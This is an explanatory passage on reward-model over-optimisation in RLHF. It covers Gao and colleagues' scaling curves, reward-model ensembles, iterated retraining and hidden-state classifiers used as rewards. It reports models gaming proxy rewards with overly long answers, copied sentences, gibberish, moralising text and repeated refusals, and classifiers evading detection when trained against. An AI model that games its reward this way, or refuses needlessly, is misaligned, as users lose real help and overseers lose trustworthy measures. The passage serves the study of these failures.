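| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
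| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer, a sponge, was selected from ten texts but lost to worse answers when there were more texts to choose from. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so the gold score can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the difference between the labels and what people want.

### Why the gold score falls

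Random error in the proxy would not by itself make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean 0. Among texts with proxy score s, the average gold score is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any increase in the proxy score is real, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to texts unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within the usual range, but a reward model that learns to favour length will also favour answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models produce very long answers in other experiments.

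In these experiments, the gold score at a given KL divergence was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. This is compatible with the gibberish from GPT-2, which appeared when nothing kept the model near its starting point. However, Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend on the training settings, and their training method already limits how much the model changes in each step.

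The same KL divergence also reflects different amounts of optimisation in different methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. In best-of-n, a divergence of 10 nats corresponds to picking the highest-scoring of 60,000 texts, but Ziegler and colleagues' model, with the same divergence, had probably been optimised much less. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

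Gao and colleagues compared writing models of only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Over-optimisation also occurs with direct methods such as DPO, which train the writing model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these methods deteriorate in a similar way at high KL divergence, sometimes before the first pass through the data ends. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that, with these methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

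### What more labels buy

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models were hardly better than guessing, whatever their size. Guessing between two texts gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, while the models averaged 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Training four times on the same 2,000 gave 0.684, so the improvement at 8,000 came from new comparisons rather than repetition. Above about 2,000, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect.

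Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it on newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They used each proxy to rank up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of answers.

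The formula comes from a simplified model in which every text has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts and reveal nothing about any others. If a fraction p of all texts could answer a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared texts are available for it. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. A similar argument limits the gain from a KL divergence of K to σ√(2K). Together, these give

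gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain therefore grows slowly with the number of labels. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests that the allowed divergence should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

In the experiments, the best gold score was close to linear in √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. But ln M accounted for 99.0%, so the results for that proxy cannot distinguish the two logarithmic formulas. Tests on the two larger proxies favoured √(ln M). The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

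The assumption of independent rewards is unrealistic, since a real reward model can generalise from one text to similar ones. The formula also bounds the gain but doesn't predict how far the score will fall after its peak. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human labels or train any models to write text. They ranked existing answers, or reweighted them by the exponential of the proxy score to imitate the ideal result of training with a KL penalty.

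### Combining several reward models

If over-optimisation exploits errors in one reward model, averaging several should help as long as they make different errors. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, averaging ten directions, each estimated from a separate set of 32 labels, raises the cosine with the true direction from 0.40 to 0.81. But one classifier trained on all 320 labels would do equally well. If all ten classifiers used the same 32 labels and the same method, they would be identical and averaging would change nothing.

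Reward models trained on the same labels can differ because training also depends on random starting weights. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that training a language model to raise one reward model's score did not necessarily raise the score from another reward model trained on the same data. Combining reward models reduced this problem, and did so more when the models had been pretrained from different random starting weights than when they differed only in their later training on preferences. Some failures remained in both cases because all the reward models made similar errors.

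*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious ways of combining scores from several reward models. One uses the lowest score, and the other lowers the average score when the models disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that such methods can substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly when the labels are noisy.

Using the lowest score from several classifiers does not create a safe maximum, at least when the classifiers are linear and read the same hidden state. If there are fewer classifiers than dimensions and their weight vectors are linearly independent, moving the hidden state in some direction raises every score, including the lowest, without limit. Penalising disagreement has the same weakness wherever the classifiers agree, as they would about a cue that appeared in all their training data. *Mitigating Reward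 Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that without extra information about unfamiliar responses, ensembles can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Wehner and Fritz found that using several classifiers on hidden states to reduce toxicity brought only marginal improvements.

### Retraining on the new text

Another remedy is to label text that the model has produced during training, retrain the reward model with those labels, and continue training. The new labels cover the kind of text on which the old reward model was unreliable.

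Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the score. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, two rounds would raise the score from 1.36 to 2.30. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The curve is also inaccurate for very short distances.

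The benefit of retraining the reward model depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times while the writing model was learning, and compared the results with those from a reward model trained once. People preferred the text produced with retraining exactly half the time for positive stories, and about 65% of the time for summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, although differences between training runs may account for part of the preference in summaries.

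Retraining cannot correct a bias that comes from the labellers themselves. The summarisation model learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% in its Reddit summaries were copied. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. New labels from the same people would have reinforced the preference for copied text.

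Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated retraining with AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for training on preferences. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from one round to the next as the reward models matched the true preferences more closely. But with some ways of choosing each round's starting weights, training did not recover from early over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that the gains from successive rounds diminish.

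### Hidden-state classifiers as the reward

A classifier on hidden states can replace the reward model, which avoids the need to train a large one. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) builds reward models from the outputs of selected attention heads, using at most 130 examples. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), a linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's averaged hidden states predicted whether a mathematical argument was correct with about 80% accuracy at every layer. That paper uses a linear reward to rank answers, which is less demanding than using it to train a model.

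In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B on such scores to reduce invented facts. Their questions asked for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, checked the claims in the answers with web search and supplied the labels. They argue that a small classifier has fewer ways than a large reward model to fit limited labels incorrectly.

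The method has the following steps:

1. One classifier finds each factual claim in an answer, and a second estimates whether it is invented.
2. For each suspicious claim, the program asks the model to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Two further classifiers score the response, one for withdrawals and one for corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning raises this score, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance from the original Gemma.

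In the last two steps, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the new text, and the classifiers read that copy's hidden states. Changes to the hidden states of the model in training have no direct effect on the reward, so the model can raise its score only by writing different text.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer invented facts than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model's ordinary answers, while 13 came from the withdrawals and corrections themselves and 35 from inserting them while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system also generated 32 responses to each suspicious claim and used the classifiers to choose one. Without inserting the corrections during writing, the reduction was 31%. The untrained Gemma achieved a similar reduction when it used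 the same monitoring and inserted its corrections, so much of the benefit did not depend on training.

The system still missed many errors. It detected 56% of the trained model's invented claims, corrected 22% of those and properly withdrew another 36%.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had raised its score without becoming more accurate, for example by making fewer claims. Its ordinary answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training, while answers with inserted corrections averaged 59.1. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on nine of ten standard tests stayed within one percentage point of their earlier values, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by two points.

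These checks are not fully independent, because Gemini both supplied the classifiers' labels and counted the invented facts at the end. If Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the classifiers could learn the same mistake and the final count would not reveal it. Web search and the researchers' manual checks reduce this risk. Prasad and colleagues report that repeated or severe corrections occasionally made the text break down.

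The main practical gain was lower cost. Scoring responses with the classifiers for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The classifiers were also nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own written ratings at choosing from 256 responses. Gemma's hidden states therefore contained information about the quality of its corrections that its ratings did not reflect.

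The same approach can reduce flattery. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) trains a classifier to recognise flattering answers from a reward model's hidden states, then combines the classifier's score with the ordinary reward. The reward model is again separate from the model that writes the answers. But this method uses the classifier's raw score, which has no upper limit.

When the classifier is applied to the hidden states of the model being trained, training can change how that model represents the target property, so that the classifier no longer detects it.

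A frozen copy avoids that problem but does not ensure that the text remains useful. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used the frozen-copy method to make Llama and Mistral models less harmful. With extended training, the models began to answer with long moralising passages or repeated refusals. These answers correctly received low harmfulness scores, but the score did not measure whether they helped the user.
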